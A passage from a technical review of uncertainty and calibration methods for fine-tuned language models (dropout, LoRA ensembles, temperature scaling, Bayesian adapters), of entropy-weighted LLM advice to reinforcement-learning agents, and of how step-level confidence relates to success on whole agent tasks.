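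Dropout barely changed the single adapter's ECE on either task. The ensemble reduced ECE by only about a sixth, while temperature scaling reduced it by more than half. The differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so half a percentage point is two or three answers.

On OpenBookQA, the ECE that Sahin and colleagues report for each method is within 0.008 of the value Samplawski and colleagues obtained with the same base model. Sahin and colleagues used the earlier paper's code, so this confirms that the results are repeatable, but a flaw in that code would affect both papers.

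Sahin and colleagues also tested their own method, which samples weights by adding noise to the training updates. It had the highest accuracy and lowest Brier score on both tasks, with an ECE of 0.030 on OpenBookQA and 0.051 on SLAKE. Each of its gradient estimates combines four separate ones, so the same number of updates can take more compute than in ordinary training. Papers that propose a method usually report favourable results for it. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports such results on Llama 3.1 8B, and Samplawski and colleagues include ScalaBL, which Samplawski helped to develop. This bias is less likely to affect comparisons between baselines that the experimenters did not invent, such as dropout and ensembles.

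The ensemble's advantage over dropout is small but consistent. Samplawski and colleagues tested both on three science question sets (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) at five model sizes. They also tested both on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, at four training-set sizes and four model sizes. The ensemble had a lower ECE than dropout in 30 of these 31 comparisons. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble in 26 of the 31.

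These tests apply dropout only to the adapter, so the passes may differ very little. Running more passes would not fix this, because it would only average more nearly identical predictions. The results may not apply to a model such as BERT, which has dropout throughout the network.

### How the training set changes the result

Each larger Winogrande training set contains the smaller ones. The table gives the ECE of Qwen3-8B on the same test questions after training on each set.

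| Training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| One adapter, temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Dropout | 0.261 | 0.225 | 0.162 | 0.053 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| Laplace | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

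Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce, because the methods' results converge as the training set grows. But the number of passes over the data also changed with the size of the set. By default they trained for 5,000 updates of four questions each, which is 125 passes over the smallest set (160 questions) and only two over the largest. The single adapter's ECE may have fallen because it trained on more distinct questions, because each one was repeated less often, or both. A developer with 160 questions could stop much earlier, and the table doesn't show how much overconfidence would then remain for an ensemble to correct.

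Temperature scaling had more labelled data to work with than the other methods. Winogrande has no separate set for fitting the temperature, so Samplawski and colleagues used 30,164 labelled questions from its largest training set. With that many labels, it would be better to train on some of them. The temperature-scaled adapter, trained on 640 questions, was 76.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.126, while an adapter trained on 10,234 questions with no correction was 85.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.053.

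A single temperature doesn't normally need so many labels. On ARC-Challenge, fitting one on 299 held-out questions lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.079 to 0.028. The held-out questions must resemble the later ones, though. A well-fitted temperature can't raise the log loss on the questions used to fit it, because a temperature of 1 would leave that loss unchanged. But when the models were trained on the largest Winogrande set, temperature scaling raised Qwen3-4B's log loss on the test questions from 0.465 to 0.475, and raised the two smaller models' log loss by more. Either the held-out questions differed from the test questions or the fit was poor.

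### Low ECE from methods that lose information

BLoB had the lowest ECE in many of these tests, sometimes because it had learned very little. After training on 640 Winogrande questions, Qwen3-0.6B with BLoB was 50.1% accurate, no better than guessing, with an ECE of 0.016. The ordinary adapter was 57.4% accurate, with an ECE of 0.401. With Qwen3-4B and larger models, BLoB was about as accurate as the other methods on Winogrande and still better calibrated than the ensemble.

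The Brier score gives a stricter test. Samplawski and colleagues add the squared errors of both options, so their scores for two-option questions are twice as large as under the definition used here. After halving, Qwen3-4B trained on 640 Winogrande questions scores 0.277 with dropout, 0.241 with an ensemble, 0.214 with temperature scaling and 0.189 with BLoB. These versions were all between 70.9% and 72.7% accurate. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score about 0.20. Dropout, the ensemble and temperature scaling all did worse than that, and only BLoB did clearly better.

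Laplace can make a model underconfident. Qwen3-8B with Laplace was 87.9% accurate on ARC-Challenge but had an ECE of 0.429. Because confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of that ECE (one minus the accuracy), so underconfidence must account for at least 0.308. Laplace's ECE on this set rose with model size, from 0.057 for the smallest model to 0.457 for the largest. However, Laplace tied for the lowest ECE in the Winogrande table after training on 10,234 questions. A developer would need to check its calibration on held-out data before relying on it, and could also use those data to fit a temperature.

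### The larger gap in 2023

The difference was much larger in the first experiments with LoRA ensembles. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for 20 epochs on each of six multiple-choice datasets and compared five ensemble members with five dropout passes. Dropout was only marginally better than a single model, while the ensemble improved both accuracy and calibration much more.

The newer models may have had less to learn from fine-tuning. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so separately trained adapters had few answers to disagree about. On Winogrande, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, the ensemble improved calibration more. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph had no baseline with temperature scaling, which fits a single number and might have achieved much of the improvement they got from averaging.

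They also tried a cheaper ensemble, which retrains only the network's last layer for each member.

| Question set | LoRA ensemble accuracy | ECE | Last-layer ensemble accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
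| MMLU, STEM | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The last-layer ensemble had a lower ECE on four of the six sets but was 9 to 37 percentage points less accurate, so its better calibration does not help someone who needs correct answers. One layer apparently has too little capacity to learn these tasks.

Averaging the adapters' predictions did not fix the overconfidence on the STEM questions, where each adapter had only 411 training examples. The ensemble's log loss was 4.04, much worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25.

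Very strong weight decay kept the loss from growing in this way. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph set it to between 100 and 1,000, compared with the usual 0.01, and applied it only to the matrix B, which starts at zero. Applying it to A alone left the loss high, and applying it to both matrices cut accuracy sharply. Even on B alone, it usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Combining it with averaging gave the lowest loss, but averaging alone was not enough.

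They also trained 20 adapters and averaged random subsets of different sizes. Larger ensembles did better on every measure, though each extra member helped less. Strong weight decay preserved more of the benefit of averaging than stopping early or keeping predictions close to the pretrained model's. They suspect this is partly because training ran long enough for the members to become different from each other.

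### LoRA ensembles against Laplace on movie reviews

Mühlematter and colleagues compared a LoRA ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on SST-2, using BERT to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. The ensemble had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score and was more than ten times faster at prediction, while Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE. An ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies was slightly more accurate than the LoRA ensemble.

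That speed depends on processing the members together, as Mühlematter and colleagues did, rather than one after another. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence about adapters trained on a few hundred examples.

Their image experiments separate the effect of LoRA from that of averaging. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary network had an ECE of 0.145. Dropout lowered it to 0.055 and an ensemble of 16 full copies lowered it to 0.100, so dropout was better calibrated, although the ensemble was more accurate. A single network with a LoRA adapter had an ECE of 0.014.

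Averaging 16 LoRA members raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.035, even though accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.5% and the Brier score improved. The members were already slightly underconfident, and averaging increased accuracy more than confidence. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error. An ensemble can therefore need its own temperature, and the fairest comparison would fit one for every method.

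### What remains at equal cost

With equal compute at prediction time, the evidence favours the ensemble over dropout on language tasks. None of these experiments equalized training, so nobody has shown that ten briefly trained adapters would beat dropout on one adapter trained for their combined time. The extra training may not matter much in practice. Samplawski and colleagues report typical runs of 5 to 20 minutes, so training ten members would take about one to three hours on one GPU. For an agent, the ten passes per decision are a bigger computational burden.

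With one forward pass per input, temperature scaling is the obvious choice if there are labelled examples similar to the inputs the model will later see. Without them, a variational adapter is often better than an ensemble and needs only one training run. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) supports this with tests on Llama 2 7B. BLoB was better calibrated than the paper's own method in these tests, but less accurate on almost all tasks. The paper describes the budgets as matched, although BLoB trains more parameters than ordinary LoRA.

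### When test data differ from training data

Ensembles should estimate uncertainty better than temperature scaling on unfamiliar inputs, because members that agree on the training data can disagree on other inputs, while temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. The evidence for this advantage is mixed.

Samplawski and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE medical images with increasing amounts of random noise. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the single adapter still had low entropy on its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so a method that was equally unsure of its right answers would look just as good. They also trained models on logic problems drawn as circuits and tested them on the same kind of problem written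 as formulas, and vice versa. All methods generalized well from circuits to formulas, but none did from formulas to circuits.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU. Averaging lowered the log loss and ECE but did not stop the model from losing knowledge it had before fine-tuning. When they trained on one group of MMLU subjects and tested on another, the AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was about 0.5 or lower for every method. They suspect that a model can't recognize questions as unfamiliar when it can answer them, which need not be a fault.

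Dropout did especially badly in the image experiments by Mühlematter and colleagues. They trained models on CIFAR-100 and used confidence to distinguish its images from those in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The AUROCs below measure how well confidence separated the image sets, not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
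| One network | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Dropout | 0.566 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of full copies | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| One network with LoRA | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| LoRA ensemble | 0.821 | 0.899 |

Dropout performed much worse than the unmodified single network, and its results varied widely between runs. The ensemble of full copies was slightly worse than one network on SVHN, so averaging did not always help. Once again, adding LoRA to a single network helped more than averaging.

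The language-model experiment closest to sequential decision-making is a test of active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to have labelled next. Samplawski and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B identify which of four formulas produced a plotted curve. The model started with ten labelled examples and chose ten more after each round of training. All the sampling methods except Laplace reached a lower log loss than the single adapters, including the temperature-scaled one. Dropout did about as well as BLoB, and ensembles did better than they had in the ordinary calibration tests. But the single adapters chose examples by entropy and the sampling methods by disagreement between samples, so the selection rule may account for part of the gap between them.

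## Does entropy flag wrong actions when a fine-tuned model guides a learning agent?

In the gridworld experiment by Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, the entropy of the fine-tuned model's advice exceeded 50% on 80% of its wrong moves. They didn't report how often it exceeded 50% on right moves, so we can't tell whether entropy distinguishes wrong moves from right ones. The agent earned far more reward with the advice than without it, but nearly all of that gain appeared without dropout. Adding dropout raised the total reward by about 2% in a single run.

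### An adviser that copies an oracle

The adviser is BERT, fine-tuned to predict an oracle's moves. To get varied examples, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison had an agent mix random moves with the oracle's, and kept only the states in which it took the oracle's move. They collected 21,500 states for the larger of two environments (4×4) and 15,000 for the smaller one (3×3). After fine-tuning, BERT matched the oracle on 90% of moves in the 4×4 environment and 93% in the 3×3 environment.

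The learning agent is a separate network that receives an image of the grid, while BERT receives a text description of the same state. The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities.

The agent receives the environment's own reward only when it reaches the goal, with up to 1 point for a fast route. Because this rare reward slows learning, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison added 0.5 points for picking up the key, 0.5 for opening the door and 0.2 for reaching the goal. They deducted 0.02 whenever the agent tried to pick up or open something in the wrong place. A perfect episode is worth a little under 2.2 points.

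### How entropy sets the weight of the advice

Each move takes four steps:

1. Describe the current state in a text prompt and give it to BERT.
2. Average BERT's action probabilities over several dropout passes, with a dropout rate of 0.1.
3. Compute the entropy H of the average.
4. Mix the averaged advice with the agent's own action probabilities, and choose an action from the result.

The mixture is

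$$P(a) = (1-H)\,P_{\text{adviser}}(a) + H\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)$$

Suppose BERT gives "move forward" a probability of 0.80 and each other action 0.05. The scaled entropy is 0.48, so BERT's advice has a weight of 0.52. If the agent gives "move forward" a probability of 0.30, the mixture gives it 0.56. If BERT instead gives "move forward" 0.96 and each other action 0.01, its advice has a weight of 0.86 and the mixture gives "move forward" 0.87.

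Shoaeinaeini and Harrison don't state the number of passes or the base of the logarithm. The formula needs scaled entropy, because the raw entropy of five actions can reach 1.61 and any value above 1 would give the advice a negative weight. They used dropout during prediction but not during fine-tuning, so the argument for treating the passes as samples from a posterior doesn't apply.

Policy shaping means combining an adviser's action probabilities with the agent's. The term comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues. Their paper, *Policy Shaping*, used simulated human feedback and multiplied the two distributions instead of averaging them. Multiplication needs no separate weight, because an adviser that gives every action the same probability leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

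Neither mixing nor multiplying the probabilities from BERT and the agent protects the agent from BERT's confident mistakes. Suppose BERT gives a wrong action a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four 0.01, while the agent gives the wrong action 0.10 and each of the others 0.225. The agent then takes the wrong action with probability 0.84 under mixing and 0.91 under multiplication.

Griffith and colleagues did have a safeguard against unreliable advice. The adviser labelled the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and their method started from an estimate C of how often such labels are correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal, considered on its own, is

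$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this probability is 0.98 when C is 0.8 but only 0.65 when C is 0.55. The entropy-weighted mixture has no term for how often the adviser is right. It uses BERT's entropy instead, which works only if that entropy is high when BERT is wrong. One could instead adjust BERT's probabilities to match its measured accuracy before mixing, for example with temperature scaling.

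### What the agent earned

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained each version for 3,040 episodes and measured the area under the reward curve, which is roughly the total reward over training.

| Version | Environment | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with dropout, weighted by entropy | 4×4 | 4,319 |
| Advice without dropout | 4×4 | 4,240 |
| Advice with dropout, fading linearly | 4×4 | 2,978 |
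| No advice | 4×4 | 938 |
| Advice with dropout, weighted by entropy | 3×3 | 4,194 |

The average reward levelled off at about 1.6 points per episode with entropy-weighted advice and 0.4 without. This gap is large enough to be strong evidence that advice helps in this task, even from one run.

The effect of dropout is much less certain. The 78-point difference over 3,040 episodes is about 0.03 points per episode, or little more than one penalty for trying to open something in the wrong place. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison used the same seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, in every run to give each version the same starting conditions. But one run per version doesn't show how much the result would vary by chance, and a 2% difference could easily disappear or reverse with another seed. Griffith and colleagues, by contrast, averaged 500 runs for each learning curve.

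Entropy-weighted advice had a 45% larger area than fading advice, whose weight fell from 1 to 0. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute the difference to entropy weighting adapting to each state. However, fading also gave the advice less weight overall and left the agent acting almost alone in the last episodes. The agent's reward declined over training with fading advice, which suggests it hadn't learned to do the task by itself. A fairer comparison would keep the weight constant at the average of 1 − H, so the two versions would differ only in whether the weight changes with the state.

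There are no results for BERT acting alone or for the trained agent without BERT. In a related experiment, *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both the teacher alone and the trained agent without it. The teacher is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and the agent consults it when the scaled entropy of the agent's own policy exceeds a threshold. The tests without the teacher used new layouts, with three runs per method.

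The two measurements can differ greatly. In a gridworld where the agent has to fetch an object, the teacher alone scored 0.310, but the agent it had guided scored 0.122. In a card-matching task, the teacher alone scored 0 and the agent scored a perfect 1. Reward earned while the teacher is still helping therefore doesn't show what the agent has learned.

Bonetta and colleagues also found that agents following a teacher's moves learned almost nothing without a separate training term for imitating those moves, even when a rule-based program replaced the vision-language model as the teacher. They excluded the teacher's moves from the PPO updates because PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the agent's own policy. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison don't describe how they handled this mismatch, so the same failure might explain why their agent did worse as the advice faded, though the two training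 methods are not identical.

### A flag rate without a false-alarm rate

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tested the uncertainty estimates by comparing entropy with one minus the top probability. They measured what they call discrimination as the share of wrong moves with uncertainty above 50%, which is a flag rate.

| Environment and method | Measure | ECE | Brier score | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
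| 4×4, one pass | Entropy | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 4×4, one pass | Top probability | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 4×4, dropout | Entropy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4×4, dropout | Top probability | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 3×3, dropout | Entropy | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 3×3, dropout | Top probability | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.75 |

A flag rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose BERT advises 1,000 moves and 900 are right. At a flag rate of 0.80, entropy flags 80 of the 100 wrong moves. If it also flags 10% of the right moves, that adds 90 false alarms, and almost half of all flags are correct. If it flags 80% of the right moves, that adds 720 false alarms, and a flagged move is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

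The comparison between one pass and dropout has the same problem. Averaging over dropout passes tends to raise entropy on every kind of move, so a rise in the flag rate from 0.76 to 0.80 could come with an equal rise in false alarms. AUROC would avoid this. The number of wrong moves is also missing, and if there were only 100, the difference would be four moves.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison illustrate the benefit of dropout with two examples of wrong advice. Without dropout, BERT advised the agent to walk into a wall, with an entropy of 23%. With dropout, it wrongly advised the agent to turn right, with an entropy of 67%. The examples come from different situations, so the situations could explain the higher entropy instead of dropout. Testing both methods on the same states would separate the two explanations.

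The first example shows how a confident error can persist in a sequential task. The advice has an entropy of 23%, so its weight is 0.77. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so BERT receives the same prompt and gives much the same advice at the next step. The agent stays there until it happens to choose another action.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison say they focus on epistemic uncertainty, but they use total entropy, which also rises when BERT splits its probability between two equally good moves. Their formula then gives good advice less weight. Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own use of entropy. Using mutual information instead would have avoided the problem without extra passes.

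### One threshold on different scales

The 50% threshold means something different for entropy than for top probability. The table shows, for five actions, which top probabilities would lead to a flag, depending on whether the remaining probability belongs to one other action or is spread evenly over the other four.

| Uncertainty measure | Remainder on one action | Remainder spread over four |
|---|---|---|
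| 1 − top probability | Never | Below 0.50 |
| Entropy, natural logarithms | Below 0.80 | Below 0.89 |
| Entropy ÷ log 5 | Never | Below 0.79 |

Raw entropy can flag an action to which BERT gives a probability of 0.85, while top probability can't flag anything above 0.50. We would therefore expect entropy to flag more actions because of the scales alone, even if it were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

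The wrong advice to turn right fits this pattern. Its uncertainty was 38% by top probability and 67% by entropy. A split of 0.62 and 0.38 between two actions has a raw entropy of 0.66.

Entropy's advantage was only two to six percentage points in the 4×4 environment and zero in the 3×3 environment, so it might disappear if each measure had its own threshold, set to give both the same false-alarm rate.

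Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also left out ensembles, which they describe as one of three kinds of uncertainty estimate, and tested only single-model methods. BERT is small enough that training five copies would have been practical, but we can't tell from this experiment whether an ensemble would have exposed errors that dropout missed.

### Was BERT overconfident?

With dropout, BERT's ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.15 when confidence was measured as one minus entropy. This doesn't show that dropout made BERT's probabilities more accurate, because one minus entropy isn't a probability of being right. ECE calculated from the top probability is easier to interpret, and it also fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26.

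Those ECEs are surprisingly high for an adviser that matched the oracle on 90% of moves. At that accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of an ECE of 0.27. The rest would have to come from underconfidence, unless BERT was much less accurate on the moves used to calculate ECE than in its final evaluation after fine-tuning.

The flag rate and the expected calibration error (ECE) give a rough idea of how often BERT was wrong. On 74% of its wrong moves, BERT's top probability was below 0.50, so its average confidence on wrong moves was at most 0.63. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE was at most 0.63 times the share of wrong moves. An ECE of 0.27 would therefore require at least 43% of the moves to be wrong. This assumes that the ECE and the flag rate come from the same moves.

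BERT may well have been that inaccurate while guiding the agent, because an agent that is still learning makes mistakes and reaches positions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The entropy results also support this. One minus entropy is usually lower than the top probability, so using it should make an underconfident adviser's ECE worse, but here it made ECE better. The published results still don't settle the question, because they don't include BERT's accuracy on those moves. They do show that the top probability was a poor forecast, since assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every move would have given a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than BERT's 0.26 or 0.27.

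Shoaeinaeini and Harrison expected better results in the smaller, 3×3 environment. They attribute its slightly lower reward to BERT being more overconfident there, and also suggest that the larger environment gave the agent more varied states to learn from. The calibration results don't support the first explanation, because ECE and Brier score were both lower in the 3×3 environment with every uncertainty measure they used. Only the flag rate for entropy was worse, at 0.75 compared with 0.80 in the larger environment. The 3% difference in reward again comes from one run in each environment.

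### A larger follow-up with a planner

*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment with a method called ULPS. Its fine-tuning examples came from A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest route. With 21,500 examples, BERT matched A* on 99.17% of moves. ULPS runs BERT eight times with dropout, scales the entropy to between 0 and 1, and mixes BERT's advice with the agent's policy using the same formula as before.

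Each version ran for 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. The fading version again started with full weight on the advice. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, had no adviser here.

| Version | 4×4 success | 4×4 reward area | 8×8 success | 8×8 reward area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULPS | 99.9% | 2,055 | 99.7% | 1,887 |
| Advice without dropout | 94.0% | 1,706 | 72.3% | 1,114 |
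| Fading advice | 74.9% | 1,866 | 0.1% | −290 |
| Q-learning | 82.4% | 1,516 | 41.4% | 627 |
| PPO without advice | 5.9% | 221 | 0.0% | −358 |

The gap between ULPS and advice without dropout is far larger than in the 2024 experiment, especially on the 8×8 grid, where ULPS averaged 15 steps, compared with 39. But Q-learning's result on the 4×4 grid shows that the task doesn't require a language model and PPO without advice is an unusually weak baseline.

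ULPS also seems to have succeeded before the agent had learned anything. It won 999 of 1,000 episodes on the 4×4 grid. The first PPO update came after 50 episodes, so the untrained agent must have reached the goal in at least 49 of those 50 with BERT's help. This shows that BERT can solve the task, but it is little evidence of whether BERT's advice teaches the agent.

BERT's high accuracy may come from seeing the same states repeatedly during fine-tuning. Bhatta and colleagues describe a layout in which the positions of the key, door and goal depend only on the size of the grid. If the 8×4 fine-tuning grid used that layout, it had at most 384 possible states (32 cells × 4 directions × 3 stages of the task), and the 21,500 examples would have included each state more than 50 times on average. If BERT memorized the correct move for every state, it would give few wrong moves on which to test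 an uncertainty measure.

The gain from dropout is also doubtful. Bhatta and colleagues tested dropout rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, each with 4, 8 and 12 passes. Eight of the nine combinations had reward areas between 2,047 and 2,056. The ninth, a rate of 0.05 with four passes, had an area of only 599, and its episodes averaged the maximum 50 steps. Four passes worked well at the other two rates, and a rate of 0.05 worked well with eight passes, so neither setting alone explains the failure, and a run may occasionally fail for unrelated reasons. All the experiments used a single seed, so chance could also explain the difference of 349 between ULPS and advice without dropout on the 4×4 grid.

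On the 8×8 grid, the version with fading advice succeeded in one of 1,000 episodes, even though BERT had nearly full control at the start. If BERT's advice was good enough for ULPS to succeed in 997 episodes, the fading version should have succeeded in many of its early ones. Some other difference between the versions must explain the gap.

Bhatta and colleagues report these figures for the adviser's uncertainty on the 4×4 grid:

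| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULPS | 99.17% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Advice without dropout | 99.17% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| PPO without advice | 99.17% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

They describe the improvement as a reduction in overconfidence. But if ULPS was 99.17% accurate, overconfidence could account for less than 0.01 of its ECE, and the remaining 0.19 would be underconfidence. However, the last row also gives an accuracy of 99.17% for an agent that had no adviser and reached the goal in 5.9% of episodes, so the accuracy column probably doesn't describe the moves behind the other three columns.

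An AUROC of 1.00 is weaker evidence when there are few errors, and Bhatta and colleagues don't report how many there were. An accuracy of 99.17% would fit one error in 120 moves, for example, and a perfect AUROC would then require only that this one move had the highest uncertainty. They also compare their AUROC with the 0.80 from the 2024 experiment, but that figure was a flag rate, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement.

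ULPS fills some gaps in the earlier work. It specifies the number of passes and how entropy is scaled, tests several dropout settings and a larger grid, and measures discrimination in a way that accounts for right moves. But it doesn't repeat the runs with other seeds, try an ensemble or test the agent without its adviser.

### How many right moves does a threshold flag?

Another experiment allows a rough estimate of the missing false-alarm rate, although it measures the agent's uncertainty instead of an adviser's. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on FrozenLake, a gridworld where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. At each step, they ran the agent's network 100 times with dropout. If the total uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they showed a language model the state and the agent's intended move and asked it to choose an action.

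They tuned the threshold separately for each language model and map size, searching between 0.10 and 1.20. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9 to suppress unreliable interventions, while a 72-billion-parameter model worked with 0.12 on 7×7 maps, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

On 6×6 maps, the agent alone reached the goal in 93% of episodes, and episodes lasted 9.49 moves on average. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as is usual in FrozenLake, the shortest route takes ten moves, so nearly all successful episodes must have followed a shortest route. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold on 55% of moves. The model changed none of those moves, and the results stayed the same.

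Even if every move in the failed episodes exceeded the threshold, about half of the moves in the successful ones must have exceeded it too, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 50%. The tuning did little to discourage these false alarms, since a flag that changes nothing doesn't reduce the reward. But the high rate shows that a threshold can flag many wrong moves simply because it flags many moves of any kind.

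When Monteiro and colleagues moved agents trained on 8×8 maps to smaller ones, the agents almost never reached the goal by themselves. Their uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step, whichever of the seven language models guided them. The two largest models raised the average reward to 0.95 on 4×4 maps by reviewing every move. The uncertainty estimate may have correctly indicated that the maps were unfamiliar, but it didn't identify which moves needed correction.

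## If every step is calibrated, is the whole task calibrated?

An agent's confidence can match its accuracy at every step and still give the wrong probability of completing the task. Step accuracy doesn't show whether errors cluster in a few runs or spread across many, or whether the agent can repair them. Asking the agent to forecast the outcome of the whole task doesn't solve the problem. When Lin and colleagues asked four models for such forecasts, all four were overconfident late in their runs.

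### Multiplying the confidence of each step

A common shortcut is to multiply the step confidences. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains that this calculation assumes that every step has the same accuracy regardless of earlier steps, and that a single error ruins the task. Its experiments show that language models don't keep a constant step accuracy on long tasks and may correct their own mistakes.

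Lin and colleagues show the effect of dependence with a two-step task in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. The agent gives each step a confidence of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the whole task. The true chance of success is 0.5 if both steps succeed only on heads, and 0 if step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails.

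The product leaves out the covariance between the steps. With Y₁ and Y₂ equal to 1 when a step is right and 0 when it is wrong, and p₁ and p₂ as the accuracies,

$$P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\text{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the steps tend to succeed in the same runs and negative when one tends to succeed in runs where the other fails. In the coin example, it is +0.25 or −0.25.

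Longer tasks leave more room for error. Here are three ways in which 100 runs of 20 steps could each have an accuracy of 95% at every step:

| Where the errors fall | Runs without an error |
|---|---|
| Five runs are wrong at every step, the other 95 at none | 95 |
| Errors are independent | about 36 |
| Every run has exactly one wrong step, with five runs wrong at each step | 0 |

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park et al., 2026) also describes combining step scores by taking the lowest one. If every step has to be right, the chance of success can't exceed the accuracy of the least accurate step, so the minimum is the most optimistic estimate the step accuracies allow. In this example the minimum is 0.95, which is correct only if the same five runs contain all the errors.

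### How far off can the product be?

With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps don't determine the chance of success. Lin and colleagues instead compare two probabilities for each step k. One is p_k, the share of all runs in which step k is right. The other is q_k, the share among runs with no earlier error. Multiplying the q_k gives the exact chance R of a run without errors, and multiplying the p_k gives the shortcut. The two products differ by at most

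$$\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_{k-1})\,p_k(1-p_k)}{R_{k-1}}}$$

where T is the number of steps, R_{k−1} is the chance of no error before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between a clean record so far and getting step k right. The shortcut is exact if a clean record doesn't change the chance of getting the next step right.

The same correlation produces a larger gap between q_k and p_k as a task goes on. For a step with an accuracy of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.007 when 90% of runs are still clean and 0.029 when 36% are. The bound also becomes less useful. For example, with 20 steps and a 10% risk of failure at each, a constant correlation of about 0.13 raises the bound above 1, where it rules out nothing.

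If a clean record makes the next step more likely to succeed, the shortcut of multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance of completing the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead links positive correlation to lower success on long tasks. It tested ten models in 23,392 episodes and compared their results on long tasks with a baseline extrapolated from short ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to positively correlated errors, since an agent tends to persist in a wrong hypothesis. However, for any given step accuracies, positive correlation raises the share of error-free runs. The shortfall therefore suggests that steps in long tasks are less accurate than steps in short ones, perhaps because the tasks are harder or because earlier mistakes remain in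 the context. It may also not be general. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% predicted by the fourth power of 0.763, although averaging the models' separate predictions would give a somewhat higher baseline.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that a curve with a single per-step reliability describes task success well. A constant q_k produces the same curve however the errors are related, so the fit doesn't show that steps are independent. The paper also reports that the risk of failure rises during a run, so a single per-step reliability is only an approximation.

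### Overconfident steps can matter more than correlated ones

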